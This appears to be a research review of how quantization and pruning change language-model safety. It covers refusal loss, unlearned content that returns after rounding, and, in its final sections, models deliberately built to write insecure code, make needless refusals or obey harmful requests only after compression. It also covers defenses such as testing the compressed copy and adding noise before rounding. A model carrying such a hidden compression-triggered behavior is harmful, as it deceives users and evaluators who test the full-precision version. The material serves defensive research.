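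Kaya compared the methods' errors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In Llama, the MXFP4 error had a similarity of 0.07 with the default rounding error, yet both lowered compliance. This again suggests that part of Llama's drop in compliance doesn't depend on the exact pattern of errors. Still, two audits of different 4-bit copies of one model can find opposite changes in refusal and both be correct.

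Kaya was the only human labeler, and the human labels cover only the forced-start test. The judge model was a 4-bit copy of a model from the same family as Qwen2.5-3B, one of the three tested models. All three are small, and each generated one reply per prompt by always taking the most likely next token.

### The direction that mediates refusal

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the activations. To find it, they subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Erasing this direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

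Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeated the procedure on compressed copies. Each copy still had such a direction, and they measured its cosine similarity to the original model's direction. They ran Wanda with two kinds of sample text.

| Copy | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM.int8() | 0.996 | 0.990 |
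| AWQ | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Half the weights deleted, Wanda with ordinary instructions | 0.539 | 0.902 |
| Half the weights deleted, Wanda with refused harmful requests | 0.351 | 0.732 |
| Half the weights deleted, smallest first | 0.337 | not reported |

Chhabra and Khalili conclude that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because they keep the original direction, but their attack results don't support such a simple link. Two Llama-2 copies were about equally far from the original direction, with similarities of 0.351 and 0.337, yet the first complied with 17% of harmful requests and the second with 60%. The original model complied with 16%. Of the two pruned Llama-3 copies, the one that stayed closer to the original direction was easier to attack.

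Some of the low similarities may also come from the method. The procedure picks the most effective direction from all layers and several token positions, and in four of the five pruned copies it picked one from a different layer or token position than in the original. Directions from different layers or positions can differ even in an unpruned network.

Refusal can change even when the refusal direction barely does, because the activations can still move along it. Kaya measured this movement just before each reply began. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal by 0.80, as expected from its greater compliance. But one Gaussian version moved by 0.66 and the MXFP4 copy by 0.61, and neither complied more. With a free start, the 4-bit copy moved even further (1.42), but its behavior didn't shift.

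The activations of Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit copy moved slightly toward refusal, also as expected. Doubling the error lowered the model's compliance the most but moved its activations away from refusal. Across versions of each model, the correlation between movement and compliance was −0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, which could be chance, and −0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B. Someone who measured only this movement would have misjudged several copies.

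### Adding noise to safety-trained models

Kaya reports that Gong and colleagues (2024) had already replaced rounding error with artificial error of the same size in tests of general ability. This reproduced the effect of quantization in some model families but not in others. Razan and Shivam (2026) compared the effects of real 4-bit error and random noise on the first word of a refusal. Modeling the error as noise predicted fewer flips than occurred, and the refusals that failed were the weakest in the original model.

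Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, added noise to the weights or activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the effect with that of 4-bit rounding. The table shows how often two judge models found a harmful reply.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Harmful, HarmBench judge (%) | Harmful, Llama Guard judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.28 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 9.03 | 21.0 | 18.3 |
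| Weak weight noise | 10.43 | 14.7 | 11.0 |
| Moderate activation noise | 12.32 | 20.3 | 19.3 |
| Stronger weight noise | 13.89 | 15.7 | 15.3 |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 13.86 | 25.7 | 37.0 |

Rounding the weights hurt refusal more than weak noise did, although the noise did more damage to text prediction. In the last two rows, perplexity is almost the same, but Llama Guard flagged more than twice as many replies as harmful after rounding. These results are hard to explain if only the amount of damage matters. However, Liu and colleagues did not make the noise the same size as the rounding error, and the last row also includes errors in the activations.

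In this study every kind of noise raised the share of harmful replies, whereas Kaya's random errors sometimes improved safety and sometimes worsened it. The size of the errors may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' weakest weight noise raised perplexity by 26%, while Kaya's random errors raised it by about 7% in Llama-3.2-3B, though on different text. In the expansion above, the second term grows with the square of the error, so a general loss of refusal could dominate once the error is large. This would also fit Peng and colleagues' (2024) finding, as reported by Kaya, that random changes to the weights leave average safety intact within a certain range.

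### Training against any disturbance

Each method for repairing refusal assumes something about what damages it. Liu and colleagues assume that refusal is fragile in general. After 100 steps of ordinary safety training, they add a few steps that compare two noisy versions of the model, one with random noise added and the other with the same noise subtracted, and shift the weights toward the version with the lower loss. This favors weights that still produce safe behavior when changed slightly.

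The extra steps took 152 seconds on top of 1,147 seconds of safety training, or 13% more, and needed a third of the peak memory. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. In copies with 4-bit weights, it cut the share of replies that the HarmBench judge rated harmful from 21.0% to 9.0%, and the extra steps did not change that figure. The extra steps helped more when the activations were also rounded to 4 bits, lowering the share that Llama Guard rated harmful from 25.0% to 17.7%.

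### Choosing a different rounding error

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, assume that the particular error matters. They change the rounding error by rescaling and rotating the weights first. Earlier methods chose these changes to keep the copy's predictions close to the original's. Wee and colleagues choose them to minimize

distance from the chat model − 0.75 × distance from the base model

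The base model is the version before it was trained as a chat assistant. The second distance covers only the 500 tokens on which the two models' probabilities differ most, since these should reflect the effect of that training. The optimization took about 26 minutes for LLaMA2-7B on one graphics processor, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, the method it extends, and the finished copy runs no slower.

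| Weights and activations at 4 bits | LLaMA3.1-8B | LLaMA2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model, SafetyBench (%) | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| OSTQuant, SafetyBench (%) | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| With the alignment loss, SafetyBench (%) | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |
| Perplexity, OSTQuant → alignment loss | 8.29 → 8.41 | 7.28 → 7.56 | 8.18 → 8.23 |

The method recovers about half of LLaMA3.1-8B's loss but only 0.3 points in Qwen2-7B. In Kharinaev and colleagues' audit, a model edited to stop refusing scored as well as the original on SafetyBench, the same multiple-choice test. The scores therefore show that the copies kept more knowledge about safety, but not that they refuse harmful requests.

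### Protecting or retraining the critical weights

Other repairs assume that a small share of the weights controls safety. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quantizes the model first, then retrains only the weights that matter most for safety. The full-precision model helps produce training data that teaches the quantized copy to prefer safe replies. This repair could work whether the safety change is noise or comes from the particular rounding error, because it corrects whatever damage a particular copy has.

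Chen and colleagues report that the repaired copies match the originals' safety while staying useful. Wee and colleagues object that the method needs extra curated data and works only with mixed-precision rounding of the weights alone.

The audit that motivates Q-resafe overstates the damage from rounding. The original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 0.3% of requests and its 4-bit AWQ copy to 42.4%, but the copy was tested with altered sampling settings. At comparable settings, the original's rate seems to have been 29.8%. The other quantization methods in the audit retrain the model. Their 4-bit copies gave harmful replies to 17 to 42% of requests after training on ten harmless examples, and to 71 to 85% after training on ten openly harmful ones. The 8-bit copies were nearly as bad, at 15 to 42% and 65 to 83% respectively, so most of the damage from these methods probably comes from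 the retraining.

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* avoids retraining. It gives each weight a score:

score = sensitivity on safety or bias examples − sensitivity on ordinary text

A weight's sensitivity is its average squared gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in the weight affects the model's loss. The method adds each weight's safety and bias scores, keeps the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4. That averages 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, more than an 8-bit copy, and 8-bit copies already rarely lose refusals. Protecting only 20% of the weights would bring the average to 6.4 bits.

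The method had its largest effects outside English. The table shows the share of safe replies to 315 harmful prompts in each language.

| Model and language | Original (%) | AWQ (%) | AWQ with protected weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, English | 83.3 | 80.6 | 90.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Korean | 15.2 | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arabic | 31.9 | 24.7 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | 87.1 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
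| Qwen2.5-7B, Korean | 81.3 | 80.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arabic | 81.4 | 77.6 | 89.1 |

Testing only in English can miss a real loss. GPTQ lowered Qwen2.5-7B's share of safe replies by 0.1 points in English, 6.8 in Korean and 9.1 in Arabic.

Keeping some of the original weights should at best restore the original's behavior, but the protected copy of Llama-3.1-8B gave more than four times as many safe replies in Korean as the original. In Korean, 58.1% of the original's replies were invalid, meaning irrelevant or not a natural sentence, and only 26.3% were unsafe. Even if every unsafe reply had become safe, the share of safe replies would have reached only 41.6%, so nearly a quarter of all replies must have gone from invalid to safe. Protecting weights is unlikely to have improved the model's Korean, and a difference between the test runs may explain part of the gain. The AWQ copy without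 protection gave unsafe replies in Korean 22.4% of the time, less often than the original, but it gave more invalid ones.

It is also unclear whether the choice of weights matters. The same study used Q-resafe's scoring rule to protect 60%, 40% and 20% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B. At each level, the rule led to fewer harmful replies on one English test and more on another. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights would show how much the scores contribute.

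Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, found some evidence that refusal depends on particular weights. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then tested it on harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused. In one pair of models, copying all the feed-forward weights restored 17 to 27 of 30 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 2 to 10. When they copied feed-forward weights four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 were the best first choice in all six searches.

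But in five of the six searches, copying more safety-trained layers sometimes reduced refusals. Protecting more weights may therefore not make a compressed copy safer, and a score that rates each weight separately can miss interactions between weights.

If the particular rounding error matters, an easier remedy is to make several copies with different quantization methods and keep one that behaves like the original. Two models shifted in Kaya's tests, but the Q4_K_M copy of each still behaved like the original. Nothing Kaya measured predicted which copies would shift, so the developer would have to test each one on harmful and harmless requests.

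## Unlearned knowledge that returns after rounding

Machine unlearning trains a model so that it can no longer produce chosen content, such as a copyrighted book or a person's private details, while keeping its other abilities. It goes further than safety training, which teaches a model to withhold content. Developers want it because laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation let people ask for the removal of their data, and retraining a large model without that data costs too much. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that rounding an unlearned model to 4 bits can bring most of the content back.

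### How unlearning works

The developer divides the training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which it should keep. The ideal result is a model that behaves as if it had trained on the retain set alone. Most methods approximate this by continuing to train the existing model to minimize

forget loss + α × retain loss

where α sets how strongly the method protects the model's other knowledge. Zhang and colleagues tested two forget losses. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and makes the forget set less and less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same but eases off once the text has become much less likely than in the original model. They used each loss alone and with two kinds of protection. One continues ordinary training on the retain set, and the other penalizes the KL divergence between the new and original models' predictions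 on that set.

They ran these six methods on MUSE, a benchmark with two collections of text, Books and News. In Books, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set comes from a fan wiki about them. News consists of BBC articles. MUSE supplies models with seven billion weights trained on both the forget and retain sets, and comparison models trained on the retain set alone.

The benchmark measures verbatim memory by giving the model the opening of a passage and scoring how closely its continuation matches the real text, from 0 to 100. It measures retained knowledge by scoring answers to questions about the retain set in the same way. The table shows both scores for Books at full precision and after plain rounding to the nearest level at 8 bits and 4 bits.

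| Model | Verbatim memory of the novels | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 → 99.0 → 85.3 | 66.9 → 65.7 → 50.5 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 → – → 13.6 | 74.5 → – → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0 → 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 → 0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0 → 0.8 → 17.9 | 44.2 → 43.7 → 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 13.0 → 12.4 → 75.6 | 33.7 → 35.1 → 51.3 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 → 0.9 → 66.0 | 58.6 → 50.5 → 53.2 |
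| NPO, KL penalty | 12.4 → 11.7 → 70.9 | 35.1 → 23.4 → 50.4 |

Zhang and colleagues report that a model unlearned with gradient ascent and a KL penalty kept 13% of its knowledge at full precision and about 89% after quantization. The two percentages evidently have different bases. The full-precision score of 13.0 is 13% of the original model's 99.8, while the 4-bit score of 75.6 is 89% of the 85.3 scored by the original's 4-bit copy. Against the full-precision original, the 4-bit figure is 76%. A model that never trained on the novels scored 14.3, so by this measure unlearning had worked completely before rounding undid most of it. Zhang and colleagues also report that, averaged over the methods that protect other abilities, the share of knowledge kept rose from 21% to 83%.

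In the right-hand column, gradient ascent with the KL penalty cut retained knowledge from 66.9 to 33.7, and rounding raised it to 51.3. The 4-bit copies of all four protected models scored between 50.4 and 53.2, close to the 50.5 of the original model's 4-bit copy. Rounding reversed both the forgetting and the side effects of unlearning, as one would expect if all these copies were nearly the same model.

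On News, the 4-bit copy of the original model scored 34.2 for verbatim memory, and the 4-bit copies of the four protected models scored between 25.0 and 34.1. GPTQ and AWQ gave scores within four points of plain rounding. At 8 bits, almost none of the content from either collection returned.

### Why small changes disappear

In the earlier rounding example, where the 4-bit step size is 0.1, unlearning could move a weight from 0.27 to 0.29, and both would still round to the same value. When nearly all weights round to the same values as before unlearning, the 4-bit copy of the unlearned model is nearly identical to the 4-bit copy of the original, which still has the knowledge.

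For a weight w with quantized value q, a change δ has no effect on the copy as long as the step size stays the same and

|w + δ − q| < ½ × step size

If a weight starts exactly at q, rounding removes a change only when the change is smaller than half a step. Most weights start elsewhere in the cell, so the same change can vanish for one weight and survive for another. The table shows what happens to a weight of 0.27 when the largest weight in its group is 0.70.

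| Weight after unlearning | Change | 4-bit value | 8-bit value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | none | 0.3 | 0.270 |
| 0.29 | +0.02 | 0.3 | 0.292 |
| 0.34 | +0.07 | 0.3 | 0.342 |
| 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.2 | 0.243 |

An increase of 0.07 leaves the 4-bit value unchanged, although it is larger than half a step, while a decrease of 0.03 changes it because the lower edge of the cell is only 0.02 away. Zhang and colleagues write in one place that a change must exceed a whole step to survive, and in a worked example that it must exceed half a step. A change of a whole step always survives. For smaller changes, if weights are spread evenly within their cells, the chance of crossing an edge is

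|δ| ÷ step size

Unlearning is designed to change weights very little. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, is 0.00001 in MUSE, compared with a peak of 0.0003 in the original training of Llama 3 8B. The retain loss also discourages large changes. The unlearned content therefore returns as a side effect of careful training, although someone could deliberately build a model whose behavior changes when it is rounded.

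Mishra and Mehreen (2026), in *QUAIL*, measured how much the weights of a LLaMA-2 7B model changed after gradient ascent with retain training on News. About 83% did not change at all. The average change was 0.00003 and the largest was 0.0165, while the 4-bit step size was about 0.268. By the formula above, only about one weight in 9,000 would get a different 4-bit value. Elsewhere they give typical 4-bit steps of 0.05 to 0.1, and even with a step of 0.05, only about one weight in 1,700 would get a different value.

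These figures also show that the explanation is incomplete. An 8-bit step is about a sixteenth as large as a 4-bit step, so at most about one weight in a hundred would change at 8 bits, yet the forgetting survived there. A small minority of weights must be enough to preserve it. The largest changes are probably the important ones, since 0.0165 is about one 8-bit step even on the coarser estimate. A weight that crosses an edge jumps a full step, usually much further than unlearning moved it, so rounding exaggerates a few changes while it erases most of them.

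### Where the knowledge returns and where it does not

Zhang and colleagues also found the effect outside MUSE, on RWKU, a benchmark for unlearning knowledge of 200 famous people. Gradient ascent lowered the score on questions about them from 76.4 to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3. After unlearning with NPO, rounding raised the score only from 36.1 to 42.7.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, repeated the MUSE test and mostly confirmed the result. SimNPO, a newer variant of NPO, reduced the score for verbatim memory of the novels to 0, but 4-bit quantization raised it to 71.3. For NPO with a KL penalty, quantization raised the score from 0 to 49.2.

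Di Gennaro and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues got different results for RMU, which scrambles the activations that the forget set produces. Rounding lowered the verbatim score on Books slightly in Di Gennaro and colleagues' test, from 11.1 to 8.4, but raised it from 14.2 to 50.5 in Zhang and colleagues' test. Before rounding, Di Gennaro and colleagues' model had a retained-knowledge score of 60.8, while Zhang and colleagues' model had a score of zero. Whether knowledge returns therefore depends on how a method is tuned as well as on which method is used.

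Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found no recovery after much heavier unlearning. They applied gradient ascent to the language model Yi-6B over 100 successive requests to forget research abstracts and computer code. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero and stayed there after 4-bit quantization.

This is a weak example of lasting removal, because the model had probably lost most of its other abilities. At a slightly lower learning rate, the same 100 requests cut accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 6.2% and on math word problems from 39.6% to zero. Accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 73.1% to 19.6%, about what guessing would give. Similarly, gradient ascent without protection in Zhang and colleagues' tests scored zero on both the novels and the retain set, with the novels at zero at every precision.

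### What resistance to rounding costs

Larger weight changes should survive rounding better than small ones, so Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to ten times the benchmark's value. When they applied it to the whole model, three of the four protected methods scored below 2 on retained knowledge. Their proposed method, SURE, therefore updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forget set, which were the top 1% or 10% in the Books tests.

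Two papers from 2026 also report unlearning that resists 4-bit rounding on MUSE. *KUDA*, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), changes one matrix in each of four layers. It pushes the model's internal representation of the forgotten text away from its original state and removes the part of each update that would most disturb the retained text. MASC, by Di Gennaro and colleagues, lowers the score of each word in the forgotten text only until it no longer clearly exceeds the scores of the most likely alternatives.

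The table shows their results on Books. Each method has its own baseline, but the three original models differ by only about two points in retained knowledge.

| Method | Verbatim memory, full precision → 4 bits | Retained knowledge, original → unlearned → unlearned at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| SURE with NPO and retain training | 0 → 0 | 66.9 → 46.1 → 43.2 |
| SURE with gradient ascent and KL penalty | 16.6 → 16.4 | 66.9 → 46.5 → 35.5 |
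| KUDA | 0.1 → 1.6 | 67.0 → 62.0 → 48.0 |
| MASC | 0.9 → 0.9 | 69.1 → 65.3 → – |

SURE has the worst side effects. Both versions of it lost about 20 points of retained knowledge before any rounding. With gradient ascent and retain training, SURE kept a retained-knowledge score of 49.3, but its score on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, fell to zero, compared with 6.7 for the same method without SURE. A developer who checked only the retain set would have missed this loss.

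Unlearning itself probably accounts for little of KUDA's drop to 48.0, since rounding alone cut the original Books model to 50.5 in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Unlearning's contribution is less clear in Fang and colleagues' tests on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. KUDA lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 48.8% to 26.3%, close to guessing, and the 4-bit copy of the unlearned model scored 25.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam questions, fell from 63.3% to 60.6% after unlearning and to 52.9% after rounding. Without an MMLU score for a 4-bit copy of the original, it is hard to tell whether unlearning made the model more fragile or this kind of rounding would have hurt the original as much.

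MASC did well on Books, but on News it reduced retained knowledge from 54.9 to 23.1. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe its retained knowledge there as "sometimes slightly lower" than that of other methods, though four of the six scored between 34 and 44. Rounding to 4 bits also brought back some of the forgotten material. The verbatim score rose from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score on questions about the articles from 19.4 to 28.8, but both stayed below those of a 4-bit model that had never trained on the articles.

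Mishra and Mehreen's method, QUAIL, trains the model until its output scores on the forget set differ from the original's by at least half a quantization step. They report that the forgetting then survives 4-bit rounding. Contrary to their argument, the gap in the outputs doesn't guarantee that weights move far enough to round to different values, because many tiny weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs. This is how the unlearned models in Zhang and colleagues' tests could behave so differently from the original while sharing nearly all of its 4-bit weights. The method may still work in practice, since requiring larger output changes tends to move the weights further.

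### Knowledge that survives unlearning

A good unlearning score at full precision can come from a small change to the weights that rounding or further training can reverse. Xu and colleagues took the Yi-6B model whose accuracy had stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding and briefly trained it on the forget set. Its accuracy returned to 78.2%, almost the original 78.9%. Training on a tenth of the forget set restored it to 67.3%, and training on unrelated text equal in amount to the full forget set restored it to 65.7%.

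The recovery with unrelated text is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained. That text did not contain the forgotten material, so most of what the model recovered must still have been stored in its weights. A model can therefore pass the 4-bit test and still hold the knowledge if unlearning moved the weights too far for rounding to reverse the change but did not destroy what they encode.

Zhang and colleagues' results apply mainly to unlearning methods that change the weights very little, so they don't show that all unlearning is superficial. Larger changes can remove knowledge more durably. When Xu and colleagues raised the learning rate on Yi-6B to 0.00003, training on the whole forget set brought accuracy back to only 2.1%, but accuracy on the retain set also stayed at 1.8%.

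Xu and colleagues found a few less destructive cases. In Qwen3-8B, a more selective form of gradient ascent cut accuracy from 78.3% to 48.5% on the forget set and from 63.0% to 56.5% on the retain set. Training on unrelated text then raised forget-set accuracy only to 53.2%. They call this forgetting "seemingly irreversible". The word "seemingly" is a sensible caution, since in Yi-6B training on unrelated text restored knowledge more slowly than training on the forget set did.

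## Models built to misbehave only after compression

Zhang and colleagues' unlearned models regained their knowledge by accident when quantized, because unlearning had changed most weights too little to alter their rounded values. Someone can also deliberately publish a full-precision model that behaves well but whose compressed copy writes insecure code or obeys harmful requests. The person who compresses the model, often a user or a volunteer who converts models for others, unknowingly activates the behavior. Researchers have built such models since at least 2021 to measure the threat and test defenses.

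### Why a harmful copy can have a harmless original

A weight can move within its rounding cell without changing the compressed copy, as long as the largest weight in its group, which sets the step size, stays fixed. For a whole network, the cells form a box with one dimension per weight, and every full-precision model inside the box compresses to the same copy.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, prove that two models can behave differently even if they quantize to the same compressed copy. They change a single weight within the range of values that round to the same number. If the weight affects one of the network's scores, the score changes but the compressed copy does not. The proof guarantees only some difference, which may be too small to matter.

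A large difference requires many weights to shift together. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and its weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1. If the weights fall at random points between multiples of 0.1, the rounding errors mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by about 0.9 (0.1 ÷ √12 × √1,000). But if every weight is 0.34, each rounds to 0.3 and the sum falls from 340 to 300. The second set of errors is only 1.4 times as large as the first in Euclidean distance, but it changes the output about 44 times as much.

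A harmful copy can therefore have a harmless original if some network inside its box behaves harmlessly. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* that the box may be too small to contain such a network, so only experiments can show whether one exists for a given model and format.

Like quantization, pruning can turn different models into the same compressed model. It discards the values of the weights it deletes, so models that differ only in weights small enough for the method to delete become identical. If a model's harmless behavior depends on those weights, pruning removes that behavior.

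### Image classifiers with hidden triggers

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021) built image classifiers that respond to a trigger, a white square in the corner of the picture, mainly after quantization. The table shows how often each network assigned CIFAR-10 images with the square to a class the researchers had chosen.

| Network | Full precision (%) | 8 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) |
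|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.3 | 30.8 | 96.2 |
| ResNet18 | 11.3 | 99.2 | 100 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.2 | 96.6 | 99.9 |

With ten classes, a network that ignored the trigger square would assign about 10% of the images to each class. At full precision, two of the networks barely respond to the trigger. VGG16 does respond to it, and its 8-bit copy behaves no worse than the original.

The same study deliberately produced the kind of uneven damage that Hooker and colleagues looked for in ordinary pruned networks. One ResNet18 recognized 98.9% of the images in a chosen class at full precision and none at 8 bits, while its accuracy on the other nine classes rose slightly, from 91.8% to 92.4%. A tester would notice the resulting nine-point drop in overall accuracy, but damage to a single image is much harder to detect. In each of ten trials with VGG16, Hong and colleagues chose one image and the wrong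 label they wanted the 8-bit copy to give it. All ten copies gave the chosen label, and average test accuracy stayed at 85.6%.

### Language models in simple formats

Egashira and colleagues extended the idea to language models and to LLM.int8() and the 4-bit formats NF4 and FP4, which all use fixed rounding levels. They built models with one of three hidden behaviors: writing insecure code, refusing harmless requests, or mentioning McDonald's in their answers. The table shows how often a code-checking program found no vulnerability in the code, and how often the other two behaviors appeared.

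| Measure and model | Original (%) | Built model, full precision (%) | Built model, 8 bits (%) | Built model, NF4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code, StarCoder-3b | 70.5 | 82.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Secure code, Phi-2 | 78.2 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 22.2 |
| Needless refusals, Gemma-2b | 0.2 | 0.7 | 25.9 | 30.5 |
| Mentions of McDonald's, Gemma-2b | 0 | 0.1 | 74.5 | 65.9 |
| Mentions of McDonald's, Phi-3-mini | 0.1 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 51.2 |

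In both code rows, the model built to misbehave was safer than the original at full precision, so a user comparing the two would have had a reason to prefer it. Phi-3-mini's safety training did not prevent the behavior.

Phi-2 showed a larger gap in code security between its original and quantized versions than StarCoder-1b did, up to 80.1 points compared with 56.3. Egashira and colleagues attribute this to Phi-2 having more large weights, which raise the step size and make its cells almost twice as wide. Wider cells allow larger changes to the original weights without changing the quantized model, so there is more room to make the original harmless. Wider cells would have this effect, but the two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison is weak evidence for the explanation.

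Dardini and colleagues found the same vulnerability in translation models, which have a different design. At 16 bits, their models translated military messages from English into Ukrainian and never confused friends with enemies in the tests. After quantization, the models reversed up to 85% of the tested identifications. The messages were synthetic and repetitive, which may have made the errors easier to build in than with real communications.

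### GGUF and the more complex formats

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that attackers can also exploit GGUF's K-quants. These formats choose each group's step size by fitting all its weights together, so changing one weight can change how the others round. An attacker therefore can't calculate the exact range within which each weight can move without changing the quantized model, but an approximate range is enough for the attack.

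One version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote secure code in 100% of the tests at full precision, compared with 71.5% for the original model. When quantized to Q3_K_S, that version wrote secure code in only 11.3% of the tests, a gap of 88.7 points. In the other eight K-quant formats tested, between 23.1% and 44.4% of its code was secure. The largest gaps for the other two behaviors were 85.0 points for mentions of McDonald's and 30.1 points for needless refusals.

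They also built chat models that obey harmful requests after being rounded to Q4_K_M. Qwen2.5-3B complied with 8.0% of such requests at full precision and 93.7% after rounding, and Llama-3.2-3B went from 0% to 75.0%. When Kaya rounded ordinary versions of these two models to the same format, neither changed significantly.

The approach worked less well against other methods. When Egashira and colleagues tried it on GPTQ, the share of secure code fell from 96.0% to 42.6%, but mentions of McDonald's rose only from 0.5% to 1.1%. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan et al., 2026) has since shown that very large weights, which cause other weights to round to zero, can extend the threat to AWQ, GPTQ and more GGUF formats.

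### Models that misbehave after pruning

Egashira, Staab and colleagues reported the same kind of result for pruning in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (October 2025). They tested the three pruning methods available in vLLM, a popular program for running language models: magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT, which adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deleted ones. The table compares the share of harmful requests fulfilled by each model with the share fulfilled by an ordinary version of the same model.

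| Model | Unpruned (%) | 20% deleted, magnitude (%) | 50% deleted, SparseGPT (%) | 50% deleted, Wanda (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, built | 9.3 | 95.7 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 7.7 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, built | 2.0 | 92.3 | 36.0 | 92.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 7.3 | 9.0 | 14.3 | 16.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B, built | 3.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 80.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, ordinary | 3.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

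The ordinary models serve as a control. Pruning the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B to 50% sparsity nearly tripled the number of harmful requests it fulfilled, but the increase was much larger in the version built to misbehave. Before pruning, the built models' average scores on five general benchmarks were within three points of the originals'.

SparseGPT activated the behavior less reliably than the other pruning methods, probably because it also changes the weights it keeps. Rounding a pruned model to 4 bits with GPTQ did not remove the behavior. The Qwen2.5-7B model built to misbehave fulfilled 76.7% of harmful requests after a form of Wanda pruning that deletes two of every four neighboring weights, and 69.3% after the pruned model was also rounded.

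### Testing the copy that will run

The most direct defense is to test the compressed copy itself. Egashira and colleagues recommended this in 2024 to users and to platforms that host models. Testing works well when the misbehavior is frequent. If a copy misbehaves in 30% of its replies, the chance that ten test replies all look normal is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If it misbehaves in 1% of replies, a tester needs about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once.

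Testers also have to check for the specific malicious behavior, because a general benchmark can miss it. The 8-bit Phi-3-mini that mentioned McDonald's in 72.3% of its answers scored 69.7% on MMLU, compared with 70.6% at full precision. A behavior that needs a trigger is even harder to find, because random test inputs won't contain the trigger. Hong and colleagues argue that checking for every possible malicious behavior is impractical, and none of these studies measured how much work a thorough check would take.

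Testing a different copy of a model can miss the misbehavior. Some of Hong and colleagues' classifiers misbehaved when a whole layer shared one step size but not when each channel had its own. Dardini and colleagues found that whether a behavior carried over from one quantization method to another depended on the method and the model as well as the number of bits. Existing tools for detecting hidden triggers offer little help, because researchers have evaluated them almost entirely on full-precision models, as Pandey and Ye (2025) note in *Quantization Blindspots*.

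Examining the weights has not been a reliable way to detect these models either. Hong and colleagues measured how sharply the loss curves around each model's weights. It usually curved more sharply for compromised models than for clean ones, but for one compromised model it curved less sharply, so the measure can't reliably tell them apart.

### Adding noise before quantization

A second defense adds a small random number to every weight before rounding, so that the rounding errors don't all point the same way. In the earlier example, 1,000 weights of 0.34 all rounded down to 0.3. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 pushes about 37% of them past 0.35, so they round up to 0.4. The rounded weights then add up to about 337 instead of 300, which is close to the original total of 340.

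Egashira and colleagues tried this on the Phi-2 model that wrote insecure code at 8 bits. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Secure code, 8 bits (%) | HumanEval, 8 bits (%) | TruthfulQA, 8 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 43.6 | 36.9 |
| 0.0001 | 32.6 | 47.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.001 | 97.5 | 47.8 | 39.7 |
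| 0.01 | 98.8 | 13.8 | 17.7 |

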